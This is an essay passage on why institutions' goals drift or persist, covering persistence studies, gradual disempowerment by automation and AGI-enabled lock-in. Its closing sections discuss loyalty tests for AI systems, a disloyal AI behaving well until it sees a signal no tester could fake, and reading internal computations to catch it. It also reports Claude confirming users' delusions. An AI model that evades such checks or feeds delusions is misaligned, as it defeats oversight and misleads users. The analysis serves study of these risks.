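Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 institutions in the Western world that were founded by 1520 and still existed in recognisable form. They included the Catholic Church, the parliaments of Iceland and the Isle of Man, and some 70 universities. Because the list includes only survivors, it doesn't show how many institutions failed. The University of Paris, which was as famous as any of them, did not survive without interruption. The French revolutionaries abolished it in 1793, and the state didn't re-establish it until 1896.

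Many long-lived institutions now do something their founders would hardly recognise. Archbishop Henry Chichele and King Henry VI founded All Souls College in Oxford in 1438 for fellows to study and to pray for the dead, particularly those who had fallen in the wars with France. A century later, it became illegal to endow prayers for souls in purgatory. The college kept its estates and its name, and today it pays scholars to do research. If we measured only how long institutions last, we would count All Souls as a success of nearly 600 years, even though it no longer provides the prayers its founders paid for.

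The Catholic Church is a better example of goals that last. Catholics still recite a creed that bishops drew up in the fourth century. The Church's other aims have changed a great deal. In 1179 a church council barred people who openly lent money at interest from communion, and the Vatican now has a bank. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the idea that people should be free to choose their religion in a Catholic country, but in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a human right. Popes also ruled a large part of central Italy for over a thousand years, until 1870.

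Whether the Church's goals count as stable depends on whether one thinks its creed or its policies are central. A believer would say that the creed is the goal and the rest was policy. That seems fair, and on that view the Church is the strongest historical evidence that an organisation can preserve a purpose for well over a millennium without help from machines.

### How staff turnover changes goals

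Much of this is the value drift that Christiano described, in which new staff pull a foundation back towards the views of the people it hires from. The founder can write a charter, but the staff decide what it means in cases it didn't foresee, and after a few decades nearly all cases are of this kind.

A simple model shows how fast this could happen. Let d be the distance between the average views of the staff and those of the population they come from. Each year a fraction m of the staff leave. If the foundation hires at random, their replacements start at a distance of 0. If it chooses and trains them carefully, they start at a fraction s of the current distance. Then

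d(next) = d × (1 − m × (1 − s))

With 5% annual turnover and random hiring, half of the founder's distinctive outlook is lost in under 14 years. If the foundation passes on 90% of that outlook to each recruit, losing half takes about 138 years. If it passes on everything, the outlook doesn't drift at any turnover rate.

The Ford Foundation is a well-known example. Edsel Ford set it up in 1936 with money from the family's car company. Forty years later his son, Henry Ford II, resigned from the board and complained in his letter that one could hardly tell from the foundation's work that it was a creature of capitalism. By then the family had given up control, and the staff held the liberal views common among educated New Yorkers.

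The Catholic Church is a rough example of the other end of the model, where s is high. Only believers apply to become priests, seminaries train them for years, and popes appoint the cardinals who elect later popes.

Departures can also work against the drift. If people like the gentle official in the Congo leave first, the staff who stay will be further from ordinary opinion than the recruits were. The drift is also only towards the views of the people who apply. The East India Company recruited young men who wanted to get rich in Bengal, and it could have replaced its whole staff every year without coming any closer to what Bengalis wanted.

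Staff turnover protects the public much better from an eccentric founder than from an organisation whose work attracts the wrong people.

### Harm that outlasts the institution

An organisation can leave people worse off even after it has lost all its power. Economists have tried to measure these lasting effects in *persistence studies*, which compare places that had different experiences in the distant past.

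From 1573 Spain required more than 200 communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mine at Huancavelica. This system, the *mita*, ended in 1812. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), the economist Melissa Dell compared households on either side of the mita's old boundary. If the land and the people were alike on both sides before 1573, a sudden difference at the line today probably results from the mita. Dell estimated that, around 2001, household consumption was about 25% lower inside the boundary and stunted growth in children about 6 percentage points more common.

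Her explanation is that large landowners outside the mita area had the influence to get roads built. The colonial government had kept large estates out of the mita area because they would have competed with the mines for workers. The mita districts still have fewer roads, and more of their farmers grow food only for themselves.

Nathan Nunn's *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008) combines shipping records with documents listing the ethnic origins of enslaved people to estimate how many people each of 52 modern African countries lost between 1400 and 1900. The countries that lost the most people relative to their land area were the poorest in 2000. If the link is causal, losses one standard deviation smaller would have made a country's income about 50% higher.

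The link might not be causal, since poor and badly governed places could have been easier to raid. But Nunn found that slave traders took more people from areas that had been densely populated, which suggests that these areas had been relatively prosperous. He also tested whether the link was causal by using the sailing distance from each country to the main slave markets, which affected how many people the traders took but, he argued, has no other effect on income today. However, being near the Caribbean or the Gulf could have affected other kinds of trade too.

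The blog post *Time-varying persistence* emphasises distrust as a reason the harm has lasted so long. Raiders often relied on local people to kidnap or betray their neighbours. Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011) found that the descendants of heavily raided groups trust their neighbours, and even their relatives, less than other Africans do.

In the Congo, Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero used Dell's method on the borders of the Abir and Anversoise rubber concessions, described in the last section. More than a century after the companies left, people inside the old borders were poorer and less healthy than their neighbours across the border, and had roughly a year less schooling. Their village chiefs provided fewer public services and were more likely to have inherited their position, which fits with the companies ruling through obedient chiefs. But the villagers were also more trusting than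 those neighbours and more willing to share.

That last result is awkward because violence supposedly destroyed trust in the areas that slave traders raided but built it in the areas where Abir's sentries took hostages. Both explanations are plausible, but a theory that can explain either result after the fact didn't predict either.

### Whether the effects are real

The most damaging criticism is statistical. Conley and Kelly (2024) point out in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that neighbouring places resemble each other. If one Peruvian village is poor, the next one probably is too, so a thousand villages provide far fewer than a thousand independent observations. Standard methods that ignore this overstate the statistical significance of chance patterns.

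To show how badly this can go wrong, Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each a "historical" value and a "modern" one. Both values varied smoothly across the map but were unrelated to each other. A standard test should report a significant link in about 5% of such cases, but it reported one in 38%, and in 8% the link looked overwhelmingly strong.

They then re-examined 30 well-known persistence studies, taking one leading result from each. Once they controlled for broad geographical patterns and allowed more strictly for the similarity of neighbours, only two results remained significant at the usual 5% level. The *p-value* of Dell's result, which is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if there were really none, rose from 0.001 to 0.19. Nunn's rose from 0.003 to 0.24, or to 0.09 with a milder correction that Conley and Kelly consider adequate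 in his case.

The mita may have done harm even though the p-value is 0.19. Conley and Kelly stress that the effects may be as large as the researchers who reported them believe, or trivial, and that the data aren't enough to determine which. Dell's own article included a version with detailed controls for location, in which the gap in consumption was still about 25% but the margin of error included zero.

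Kelly had been circulating the criticism since 2019, and Voth (2020) replied to it in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery*. Voth, who has written several persistence studies, accepts that some results are spurious but concludes that persistence is real. His simplest evidence is that national income per person in 1500 still explains 20% of the variation in incomes in 1998, although under standard growth theory poor countries should catch up within decades.

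Voth also criticises some research on his own side of the debate. One famous paper claims that technology in 1000 BC predicts wealth today. Voth questions how this could be true when the same technology poorly predicts wealth at the time of Christ or Luther. Many of the places studied have also changed populations since 1000 BC. Conley and Kelly found that the result disappears when they account for differences between world regions.

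Voth has more confidence in studies that measure the same attitude at two different times. He and Nico Voigtländer found that German towns that massacred Jews during the Black Death were more violently antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s. That result has a p-value of 0.07 in Conley and Kelly's test, making it one of the more robust results they tested.

The two camps have since come to agree more about method. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, provide software to detect and correct one form of the problem. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, say persistence studies have produced profound insights, but also describe common mistakes in the best-known ones. In the review *Persistence* (2023), Jaime Sevilla re-analysed seven papers and found "moderate evidence" that parents pass on effects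 of distant events to their descendants.

The evidence that these effects persist seems moderate. It would be strange if two centuries of forced labour left no trace, and several studies with different designs point the same way, but the exact estimates of the effects' size are not very reliable. The Congo study was not one of the thirty studies. It compares people on either side of a border, which should make it less vulnerable to broad geographical patterns, though the mita study was supposed to have the same advantage.

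### From centuries to permanence

Even the strongest of these effects are short-lived compared with humanity's whole future. If income in 1500 explains 20% of the variation today, the correlation between the two is about 0.45. If that correlation keeps shrinking at the same rate, multiplying by 0.45 every 500 years, it will be below 0.01 after 3,000 years, which is too small to detect. Some early leads have also reversed. The sugar islands of the Caribbean were once among the richest places in the world, and Voth notes that China led Europe in technology for centuries before falling behind.

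Control over resources has also decayed, through takeovers, conquest, confiscation and the slow replacement of staff. But past decay doesn't prove that decay is inevitable. An organisation with a constant yearly risk of ending, however low, will eventually end, whereas one whose risk falls fast enough could last forever. If an institution's yearly risk is 1% in its first century and halves in each century after that, it has about a 13% chance of surviving forever. This is the arithmetic behind MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity, in which each period of security makes a longer one possible.

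No dataset of companies or states shows a hazard rate that falls in this way, but all of them come from a world in which rulers died, staff retired and institutions had rivals nearby.

Temporary harm could still have permanent results in such a world. People whom an institution has kept poor and badly schooled for two hundred years have little say in what their society decides during that time. If one of those decisions can't be undone, their descendants will live with it long after the poverty has faded.

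## What changes when organisations no longer need people

The organisations described so far depended on large numbers of people. The East India Company needed weavers and soldiers, Leopold's officials needed villagers to collect rubber, and the Soviet Communist Party needed engineers, clerks and prison guards. An organisation that killed or drove away too many of them damaged itself. AI that could do these people's jobs would remove that check. It would also end the staff turnover that pulls an organisation's goals back towards ordinary opinion.

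### Why it matters that institutions need people

*Implicit alignment* means that an institution serves human interests because it needs people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers or customers. Kulveit and colleagues contrast it with explicit control, such as voting, going on strike or boycotting a shop. They suspect that most people underestimate the importance of implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

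The argument starts with the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because coffee drinkers have money, which most of them earn by doing useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. If AI does the harder tasks as well, most people will lose their wages, and companies will produce for whoever still has money. A company that kept its human staff out of loyalty would lose business to cheaper and faster competitors.

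States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry guns. Kulveit and colleagues follow Tilly in arguing that rulers extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which helped defeat the hardliners' coup. A government with automated police and armed drones would not have to worry about this, and it could use surveillance to stop a protest before it began.

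Ideas have always needed living believers to survive. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. Communities that adopt very harmful beliefs tend to fail, which has limited the damage such beliefs can do. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, a doctrine could keep spreading after it had ruined its followers.

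Problems in one of these systems can spread to the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing their staff can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. The state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them, so the payments would last only as long as the government wanted them to.

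Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable, and may even grow richer, but have less and less say in what the economy produces, as in the shipping company's world in 2400. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. Relative disempowerment would be enough to lose most of the future's value.

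An institution does not acquire bad goals just because it no longer needs people. A good hospital that automated its wards would not start harming its patients. But if its managers began to pursue bad goals, there would be no nurses to threaten a walkout.

### States that live on oil

Some states, called *rentier states*, already get most of their income from sources such as oil exports and collect little tax from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as their main example of what happens when a government needs its people less. If they are right, we would expect oil-rich governments to give their citizens less say.

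In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were, on average, less democratic than other countries at similar incomes. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for more police.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past, in some cases as far back as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became less so.

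Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies only after governments nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poor countries. The timing fits the theory well, because the theory is about government income rather than oil reserves. But it also means that the evidence covers only a few decades, and many of the countries are neighbouring monarchies with powerful foreign allies.

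The link between taxes and democracy is weaker than the slogan "no taxation without representation" implies. Ross's *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004) found that taxes made governments more democratic when they were high compared with the services people received, but that high taxes alone did not. Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) describes an experiment in an Indonesian district that led some people to think of the local budget as their own taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. The first group was keener to monitor the government, but people also cared about a windfall if they knew how officials were spending it.

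Governments funded by oil or diamonds treat their citizens in very different ways. Kuwaitis pay no income tax, and most who have jobs work for the state, but in 2024 the emir suspended their elected parliament for up to four years. Equatorial Guinea has had the same president since 1979, and much of its population stayed poor through an oil boom. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Botswana's government has relied largely on diamond revenue for decades, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had ruled since independence. Oil probably helps dictators stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies.

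The Gulf states also expose a gap in the theory, because being needed protects people only if they can refuse to cooperate. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of Qatar's population and do most of the work. The country could not function without them, yet they have almost no political influence, because an employer can replace any one of them and the state can deport anyone who organises a protest. The villagers who collected rubber for Leopold were also indispensable, but this did not protect them.

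Every government so far has relied on human soldiers and officials, so even the richest oil state is only a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Why companies stop growing

Needing people has also kept organisations small. Suppose that each worker in a company produces one unit, but that coordinating n workers costs kn² units, because each of them has to deal with more colleagues as the company grows. The company's net output is

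n − kn²

which is highest when n is 1/(2k). If k is 1/20,000, the best size is 10,000 workers, and a bigger company would produce less than a smaller one.

Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that most of the cost of coordinating workers comes from differences in what people want. Employees hide mistakes, exaggerate their budgets and compete for promotion, so companies spend a lot on monitoring them. If all the workers were copies of an AI that shared the owner's goals, they could ask each other for information and get honest answers. In one example, removing 90% of the coordination cost would raise a company's best size from 10,000 workers to 100,000.

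Companies that could manage this would have good reasons to merge. A steel monopoly and a shipbuilding monopoly each add a mark-up to their prices, so the shipbuilder buys less steel than would be efficient. If one company owned both, it could supply its shipyard with steel at cost, build more ships and make more profit than the two did separately. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that a whole country could do something similar by placing its economy under copies of one AI that obeyed a supreme leader. It might then outcompete every country that refused to do the same.

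The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling but disagreed about what follows from it. When he worked in large companies, his difficulty was that the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand easily, not that his goals differed from his employer's. Even perfectly loyal workers would still have to pass information around. Shah also pointed out that monopolies already want to merge and that the law stops them. He was therefore less worried about companies than about authoritarian governments, which have no competition authority above them.

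Wei Dai replied that countries limit monopolies partly because monopolies are inefficient, and that they would have less reason to do so once AI had removed the inefficiency. He argued that countries that kept limiting them would slowly fall behind and have little influence on how humanity uses the rest of the universe. Shah doubted that this amounts to competition, because a country with a less efficient economy doesn't disappear, but he accepted that military rivalry would create real pressure. By the end he was more convinced that conflicting goals harm companies more than poor communication does, but he still expected voters who fear concentrated power to resist it. Wei Dai recalled that many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet planning to outperform free markets, and took this as a warning about theories like his own.

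Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive. The copies could review every piece of code and every negotiation, and share what they learned without loss. A company like this could also copy itself accurately, so Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking that companies can't evolve, that they copy themselves badly, would no longer apply. Patel gives a 25% chance that automated firms will look roughly like this.

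He doesn't think one giant firm is inevitable, because a company's internal plans can become unrealistic unless profits and losses correct them. He also expects the principal-agent problem to return in a worse form, because the AI managers would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. The company would pursue its goals much more effectively, but its owners would find it harder to tell what those goals were.

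### Local knowledge and head offices

The economist Friedrich Hayek had a different explanation for why one organisation can't run everything. In 1945 he argued that no central planner could ever collect the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among millions of people, such as a shopkeeper who knows what the neighbours like to eat. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to this argument once AI can record such knowledge and process it all in one place.

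In their model, a head office and N local managers put effort into a business. If the managers' knowledge can't leave their heads, the business does better when they own their own branches, because they then have more reason to learn about their customers. Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on effort, α is the fraction of that return a manager could get without the head office, and K is the number of branches the head office can keep track of. If a shop chain has 100 branches and an α of 0.2, and the head office can keep track of only 50 branches, λ must be about 2.4 for the formula to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets the head office keep track of all 100, a λ of about 1.2 is enough.

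Retail has been centralising for decades. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research that links such concentration to spending on information technology. But motorways and cheap imports also helped the big chains, and nearly all of the change came before modern AI.

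They also give reasons why central control might not extend to every decision. AI still learns badly from rare cases, people may insist on human judges and pilots, and radio signals take minutes to reach Mars. The shipping company would have to let many decisions be made on site at its mines in the asteroid belt. But if copies of the same AI ran the mines, local decisions would serve the same goal as central ones.

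### Firms that trade only with each other

A company without human workers would still need customers, but those customers could be other automated companies. *Ascended Economy?* (Scott Alexander, 2016) describes how this could happen to a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses the car to drive her child to football. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software, one sensible decision at a time, and an automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and the company has no connection with anything a person wants.

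In the simplest version there are only two companies. One buys steel and makes mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and makes steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they can keep growing until they have turned everything within reach into steel and robots.

Alexander doubts that anyone would deliberately create a closed loop of companies that sell only to each other. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and nobody gains by funding such a loop. He also thinks people should always be the "stockholders of last resort". One company may own another, but the chain of ownership should eventually lead to a human being.

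Automated organisations could also cause harm by accident. Two pricing programs once raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million by reacting to each other. Small errors could also add up over a long chain of suppliers. If each of a hundred companies served the next one's aims with 99% accuracy, and the errors never cancelled out, only about 37% of the original purpose would remain.

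Ownership is a weaker safeguard than Alexander suggests, because not every chain of owners ends with a person. Foundations, for example, have no owners. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about three quarters of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk. Its board currently consists of people, who can use their judgement. But if a foundation like this owned both the steel company and the robot company, and its trustees handed their work to an AI that followed the charter to the letter, no person would ultimately own or control either company, and the arrangement would be legal. Alexander mentions a similar case, in which a philanthropist sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research for ever. He assumes that such bodies would hold a tiny share of all money, but one that reinvested its returns for long enough might grow large.

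Some lawyers want to go further and give AI systems companies of their own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form called the A-corp and considers the objection that it would speed up gradual disempowerment. It replies that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, and that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

### Whether owners and voters would stay in charge

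Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a similar objection to the whole theory. People who lose their wages don't necessarily lose their wealth. Somebody owns the machines, and aligned AI systems would invest the owners' money at least as well as a human fund manager. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages. People with money would still decide which films and songs succeed, even if AI made them. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence, because few people own much. But he can't see how the leaders of the main states and AI companies would lose theirs, because truthful AI advisers would warn them and only a few dozen people would have to agree on a solution.

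He concludes that the convincing versions of the theory describe two familiar dangers: misaligned AI, and the concentration of power among a few people. He guesses that a future in which aligned AI leaves everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as either. The process would also be slow, so people could study it and respond as it happened.

Kulveit replied that Davidson misunderstands large organisations. The people at the top often serve the organisation more than it serves them, and a government's AI would probably be loyal to the state rather than to its leader. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of the King, who has no say in how the government spends it. Another reader objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, and James II lost his throne to an invader with support in Parliament. Davidson asked why leaders who saw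 this coming would not just change the AI's goals.

One answer is that they may not want to, like the shipping company's directors, who could stop the freighters at any time. Davidson's objection therefore weakens the case about misaligned institutions less than it weakens the broader theory. If a few dozen people ran the world's main states and companies for their own purposes, those institutions would still be misaligned. If he is right, we should worry more about who controls these organisations and less about everybody losing control at once.

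The argument about property is harder to settle. One reply to Davidson was that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Another was that wages are a form of insurance, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while someone who lives entirely on investments may starve if the government or a thief takes them. Defenders of Davidson's view answered that AI systems face the same legal barriers to investing, so the barriers favour a small group of human investors over everyone else.

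Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. In his scenario, about twenty companies offer AI systems that give their users a small advantage over other people and spend more than 99% of what they control on aims of their own. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind, and people adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but it requires AI that is somewhat misaligned. He suspects that such partial misalignment wouldn't last, since even moderately helpful AI systems could soon work out how to align their successors properly.

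*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful test for all these cases, which is whether people can still reverse a decision. A parliament that lets AI draft every law has lost little if it can repeal those laws, but a great deal if the army, the tax office and the power grid would keep operating as before after a repeal. Botswana's voters passed this test in 2024 when they voted out their government, but they depended on human officials and soldiers to respect the result.

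### Whether people would resist

People fight to keep their jobs, votes and savings. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. The people who lose their jobs to AI are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than the textile workers could.

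Another objection in the critique is that countries are unlikely to all go the same way. The European Union has strong rules on employment and social security, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States has mostly left its companies alone. A global and permanent disaster would have to happen despite all these differences.

The critique seems right that people will resist, but strikes work because employers need the strikers. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI after a strike of nearly five months, during which the studios could hardly make new scripted shows. The textile workers had much less leverage, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them. Resistance is most likely to succeed early, while organisations still depend on the people who resist, so Davidson's advice to wait before responding is risky. The critique also concedes that a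 failed revolt can strengthen the people in power, and it doesn't specify when resistance would succeed.

Differences between countries help only if the more cautious ones can keep up. Shah and Wei Dai could not agree on this point.

### Measuring dependence on people

Employment figures may not give much warning before organisations stop needing people. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which companies can employ people, machines or both. If companies mix the two, the human share falls gradually as AI improves. If the economy has already split into human-only and machine-only companies, a small improvement in AI can wipe out the human-only companies all at once.

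Governments have hardly begun to lose their dependence on taxpayers. Income and payroll taxes still bring in more than four fifths of US federal revenue. Some of that is tax on investment income, but most is tax on people's work.

A separate question is whether people who use AI still make their own decisions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or leave important personal decisions to the AI. In some, Claude confirmed users' delusions that spies were following them. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word, which some later regretted sending.

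Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300. About 1 in 2,000 contained signs that a user's beliefs had actually become distorted. This is probably an underestimate, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to mention it. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

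These numbers are relevant to whether people could still judge an institution for themselves, but they describe individual users and don't measure whether companies or states need people less. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only be because different people were leaving ratings. Users also gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its AI to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse without anyone intending it.

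## How an institution could fix its goals permanently

An institution that no longer needed people could ignore their wishes, but it could still lose power or change its goals. A rival might defeat it, its leaders might die, or its AI systems might gradually come to pursue something else. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would allow an institution to remove these dangers and pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They mainly claim that this is feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would try to build such an institution and succeed.

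### Four reasons governments have fallen

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that have made governments unstable: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion from within. They don't claim the list is complete.

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. Foreign powers can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreign powers to defeat or pressure it. No world government has ever existed, but this is weak evidence that none will, because until recently nobody had the technology to run one.

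Death matters because a new leader may want something different from the old one. Medicine might one day stop ageing, and AI systems don't age. Researchers disagree about how much difference this would make. Anders Sandberg of Oxford University used a database of political leaders to model what would happen if authoritarian rulers never aged. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report his finding that this would add only four years to their average of about 12 in power. Ambitious colleagues remove most dictators before they can die of old age. Bryan Caplan, by contrast, thought there was an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

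Sandberg's result is less reassuring than it looks, because it comes from removing only one of the four causes. If the risks are constant, a ruler who lasts 12 years on average has a yearly risk of losing power of about 8.3%, and Sandberg's figures imply that ageing accounts for about 2.1 percentage points of it. A ruler who stopped ageing would last 16 years on average. One who aged but faced no threat from rivals or rebels would last 48, and one who faced neither ageing nor these threats would never lose power. Removing one cause therefore extends a ruler's time in power much more when the others are also removed.

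New technology has often favoured new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. This source of change would end at *technological maturity*, the point at which people have invented every major technology, but it might stop mattering earlier. A new invention can bring down a government whose opponents are nearly as strong, but a vastly stronger government could adopt the invention itself and stay ahead.

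Rebellions succeed when soldiers and officials join them or stand aside, or when the rebels can beat a loyal army. If AI systems that shared the institution's goals did the work of soldiers and officials, none would change sides, and with enough of these systems, nobody else could beat them.

Apart from world government, these remedies depend largely on AI that keeps the same goals for a very long time. An institution would have to store its goals without damage and make sure its AI systems kept following them.

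### Storing a goal

A written charter records too little to fix an institution's goals permanently. The Bible has influenced people for two thousand years, but nobody can ask its writers about a technology they had never heard of. With AGI, an institution could store a mind instead of a text. This might be a *whole-brain emulation*, a computer model of one person's brain detailed enough to think as that person would. Or it might be an AI system that had talked with the founders at length about how to apply their goals in difficult cases. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means.

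Stored data decays as individual bits flip from 0 to 1 or back. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit, compare them regularly, and reset them all to the majority value. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between checks. With three copies, at least two would have to flip to cause an error, which has a probability of about 3 in a million. With five copies, the probability is about 1 in 100 million. Each extra pair of copies makes an error roughly 300 times less likely, and engineers also have codes that need less storage.

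The institution also has to think with its stored mind, and a long computation has many steps at which something can go wrong. It can run each part on several machines and pass the most common answer on to the next part. The number of machines it needs rises only with the logarithm of the number of operations, w, so the total work is proportional to

w log w

where an unprotected computation would take w. If a computation grows from a trillion operations to a million trillion, the logarithm rises from 12 to 18, so each operation needs only about half as many machines again. The idea goes back to lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1952.

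These methods work only if errors are independent. A meteorite that hits a data centre destroys every copy in the building, so the institution would need copies on several continents and eventually on other planets. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. At that rate, humanity would have an even chance of lasting nearly 700,000 years. An AI-run institution should be sturdier, because it couldn't catch a disease. The worst asteroids and volcanoes also do most of their damage by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, which wouldn't stop machines that run on nuclear power. In one or two billion years the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, and any institution that hadn't left by then would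 end.

### Checking for drift

Even a perfect copy of an AI system can change its goals once it starts to work, because a system that acts in the world has to keep learning. If engineers could keep its goals in a separate file, learning wouldn't change them. But people's values seem to be mixed up with their habits and intuitions, and the same may be true of AI. Goals also rely on concepts whose meaning can change. For example, the shipping company's AI has instructions to enlarge the fleet. If the company's engineers invent a magnetic launcher that throws ore across the asteroid belt without a hull around it, the AI will have to decide whether launchers count as part of the fleet.

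For decisions like this, the company could start up the original mind, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also start up many copies and give each of them the arguments in a different order. If their answers depended on the order, something would be wrong. A majority vote would remove most random errors. If each copy has a 10% chance of misjudging a case, a majority of five copies gets it wrong about 0.9% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 0.03%. Voting does not help against a flaw that all the copies share. If a clever but mistaken argument persuades one copy whatever the order of the arguments, it will probably persuade the rest.

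An institution could reset the AI systems in routine jobs to a tested state every day. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could save one AI model whose loyalty it had confirmed and keep restoring all its AI workers from that copy.

Research is harder, because an AI that designs engines, for example, has to remember what it has learned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose having copies of the AI that have learned less approve each design. The institution could also test the AI's loyalty in simulated crises. But a disloyal system might behave well until it saw something no tester could fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. To catch it, supervisors would have to read its internal computations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit this may be difficult, but think an institution willing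 to give up a lot for readable AI could more likely than not get it.

Some arguments might still change the goals of every system that encountered them. A sufficiently cautious institution could ban those arguments, stop all philosophy, or in the extreme case stop all technological progress so that no unfamiliar question ever came up. How much an institution sacrifices by doing this depends on its goals, and those with the worst goals may sacrifice the least. A society that wanted to find out what is good would have to give up that search, whereas a company that only wants more freighters would lose very little by banning philosophy.

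If AI systems can suffer, constantly resetting and testing them might itself be a great wrong. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise this problem but don't try to solve it, partly because unscrupulous institutions would ignore it.

### Suppressing rivals

If the institution were already dominant and had as many loyal AI systems as it wanted, refusing to work for it would achieve nothing. Its opponents could harm it only by taking action against it, such as building a weapon. It would have to stop them from gaining enough military power to threaten it and from leaving for parts of space that it didn't control. It might not have to censor them. Dictators today fear ideas because their soldiers and officials may come to believe them, but the institution's soldiers and officials would be machines that had passed the loyalty tests. It would need censorship only if certain arguments could corrupt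 the machines, or if a widely known technology was too dangerous to let others have.

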